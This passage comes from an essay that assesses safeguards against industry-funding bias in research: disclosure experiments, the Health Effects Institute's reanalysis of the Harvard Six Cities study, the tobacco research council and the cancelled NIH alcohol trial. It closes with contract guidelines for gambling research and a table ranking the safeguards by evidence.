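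Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

A weakness of the coin experiment is that the average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the coins, and the inflated advice offset this. Individual guesses were nevertheless further from the truth than without disclosure. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

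The second experiment avoided much of this problem by using house prices, which people judged better. It had 261 participants, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested an average of $236,137, while those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings to those in the first experiment.

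Later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three sets. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when professional norms put the client first.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any suggestion outside it was a lie. A doctor or scientist with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe their own advice, which is also hard to prove wrong. The objection is reasonable, though Cain has a stake in defending the original result. Deck and Tracy offer some independent support in *Keeping a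 Clean Reputation*, which studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still worsen bias.

### How readers of research use disclosure

These experiments apply only partly to research papers. A scientist usually settles the methods before writing the disclosure, and peer reviewers limit how far the conclusions can go beyond the results. Cain and Banker also describe people who follow advice they distrust because refusing would seem rude. Someone reading a journal alone has little reason to feel that pressure.

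Several experiments tested how readers respond to funding disclosures. In one, Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, varying the quality of the methods and the stated funder (NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012)). Doctors had less confidence in the industry-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, while government funding inspired the most confidence, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors also noticed good methods. But discounting a sound trial because of its funder can be a mistake, as defenders of industry-funded gambling research argue.

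Disclosure did not clearly sway other readers. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) found that disclosing industry funding did not change how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) found no evidence that including this information had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

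Peer reviewers matter more than ordinary readers because they can recommend changes or rejection. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) describes a randomised trial of nearly 1,500 papers submitted to an emergency medicine journal over four years. Reviewers did not take authors' disclosures into account, probably because nobody had told them how to. A journal could give clearer instructions, such as asking reviewers of company-funded papers to check the registered plan.

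Disclosure in gambling research has been patchy. McAuliffe and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest statement in 38 of 78 articles on safer gambling products. In Louderback and colleagues' more recent sample, 78% of studies had one, but only 13% listed any author's past funding. The disclosure record of the casinos' research fund, the National Center for Responsible Gaming, is disputed. Kim and colleagues cite critics who checked 30 papers it had funded and found that fewer than half acknowledged the money. The center's senior director replied that about 75% of 173 funded studies had acknowledged it.

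Like registration, disclosure cannot supply the studies that nobody funded, though researchers still need it to compare funded with unfunded work.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston deals with industry influence before a study begins. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle manufacturers created it in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and each side has typically provided about half of its core budget. The EPA regulates the manufacturers, so the two often have opposite interests in what the research finds.

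The institute separates the sponsors from decisions about individual studies. An independent board governs it. A research committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees projects, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the findings, whether or not they suit the sponsors, along with the review committee's commentary. It does not recommend policies. Sponsors can suggest priorities when the institute plans its research, so they have some influence over its agenda.

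The institute's best-known test involved the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

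The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked the data against original records and repeated the Harvard calculations. Then it tried other statistical methods and tested other possible explanations, such as differences between cities in income, education and climate. It also reanalysed a much larger American Cancer Society study.

In 2000 the team reported that the Harvard data were sound and that it had obtained nearly the same results. The link between fine particles and death held in most of the alternative analyses. The team also found complications, including a stronger link among less educated people and, in the larger study, a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide.

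This is good evidence that researchers can reach a conclusion that half their funders would not want, since vehicle makers would have gained from a finding that the Harvard study was wrong. Outsiders were also given access to confidential data, so they could test the result without personal records becoming public. But the new limits affected power stations and factories too, so vehicle makers were not the only companies with something at stake. This is also a single case, and there is no comparable institute funded by industry alone to show what would have happened otherwise.

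The reanalysis was a test of outcome bias. Its question came from a public dispute, so the case shows little about how the institute chooses its other topics. The institute's original subject was also limited to the health effects of emissions. Even excellent research on that subject would not show whether a city should build a railway instead of a road.

### The tobacco council and the alcohol trial

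The tobacco industry's research council shared some of these features, including a board of outside scientists that reviewed grants, but all its money came from companies with the same interest. In December 1953 the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*. The companies announced the council the next month.

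Industry lawyers selected some "special projects" outside the normal review by the council's scientific board, often for their value in lawsuits. Even the ordinary grants could help the companies, because research on the basic biology of cancer let them say that the science was unsettled. Many of the scientists were free to publish whatever they found, but this did not make the council study the dangers of cigarettes. In 1998 the companies agreed to close the council under legal settlements with American states.

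The alcohol trial is a harder case for supporters of joint funding because it had a public partner. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to assign about 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none, and to compare their rates of heart disease and diabetes. Five large drinks companies pledged about two-thirds of the expected cost of about $100 million. They did so through a separate foundation, which was supposed to keep them away from the research.

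The NIH ended the trial in June 2018, after 105 people had enrolled. An internal inquiry found that staff at its alcohol institute had sought industry money before the trial was approved, hidden some of their contacts with industry from colleagues and favoured one research team. Scientists had presented the idea to companies as a chance to show that moderate drinking was healthy. The inquiry also found that the trial was too small and too short to detect some likely harms, especially cancer. The lead researcher defended the work's scientific integrity.

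The researchers had registered this trial, and the drinks companies' funding was public. Registration and disclosure did not correct the design, which could detect benefits to the heart but would probably miss cancers. Using the foundation as an intermediary did not help either, because the important conversations took place before it passed on any money.

The public partner must therefore be willing to ask questions that the industry dislikes. The EPA had its own reasons to find out whether pollution killed people, while officials at the alcohol institute wanted the companies' money for a trial they already favoured. Gambling could have the same problem, because a government that depends on gambling taxes may add money to a joint institute without adding an interest opposed to the industry's.

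### Contract terms

Researchers who accept company money without such an institute can still negotiate the terms. Kim and colleagues offer six guidelines for gambling research, based on the Canadian psychologists' code of ethics. They ask researchers to:

- learn about the ethical problems before applying, especially from alcohol and tobacco research;
- check the funder's priorities, keep full autonomy over the research and its publication, and make sure future funding does not depend on the results;
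- accept money only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, including the risk that someone will use the results to justify more gambling;
- set out the terms clearly and reduce conflicts of interest;
- tell participants who is paying as part of informed consent;
- disclose current and past ties when presenting or publishing, even if nobody requires it.

The publication terms address conditions that some funders have imposed. Kim and colleagues describe one Canadian funder that could ask for changes and made researchers wait 60 days to publish after its chosen experts had reviewed the final report. Another required the report 30 days before its release so that the government could preview it, but not approve it. A third imposed no such conditions. Kim and colleagues knew of no case in which a funder had demanded changes before a paper went to a journal. A fixed delay does much less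 harm than a veto, because the funder cannot extend it if the findings are unwelcome.

Grant renewal is harder to control. A funder can promise in a contract that the next grant will not depend on results, then decline to renew after disappointing results and say that its priorities have changed. A single long grant would weaken the pressure on researchers to please the funder, as would letting an independent committee decide on renewals.

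None of the six guidelines deals separately with data, although Kim and colleagues count access to players' records among the main benefits of working with the industry. Researchers' general autonomy is of limited use if a company can withdraw its records halfway through a study. A contract should specify which records the company will provide, who keeps a copy, whether other researchers can check the analysis and what happens if the company objects to the findings.

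Kim and colleagues acknowledge that most criticism of gambling research is about its questions rather than its results. Their advice to learn the funder's priorities helps researchers decide whether to apply, but it does not change those priorities. The paper also offers no evidence that researchers who follow the guidelines produce less biased work.

### Ranking the evidence

Registration ranks first because a large change followed it and other outcomes in the newer trials suggest how it could have worked. Joint funding ranks second, based on one demanding case. Disclosure has had the most rigorous tests, but they give it little support as a remedy on its own.

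| Rank | Safeguard | Bias it can reduce | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registration | Outcome bias from changing the plan | Moderate: a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, with other possible causes |
| 2 | Joint funding | Outcome bias, and agenda bias if the public partner has different interests | Limited: one successful reanalysis, and a failed trial that also had a public partner |
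| 3 | Funding disclosure | Readers' misplaced trust in biased results | Weak: randomised studies with mixed results, some of them harmful |
| 4 | Contract terms | Suppression of results and pressure over renewal | Untested: reasonable guidelines, but no comparison of outcomes |

No one has tested whether joint funding affects agenda bias. Researchers could compare the proposals rejected by a jointly funded institute with those rejected by a company-funded programme in the same field, to see whether either turned down studies of the product more often than studies of its users.
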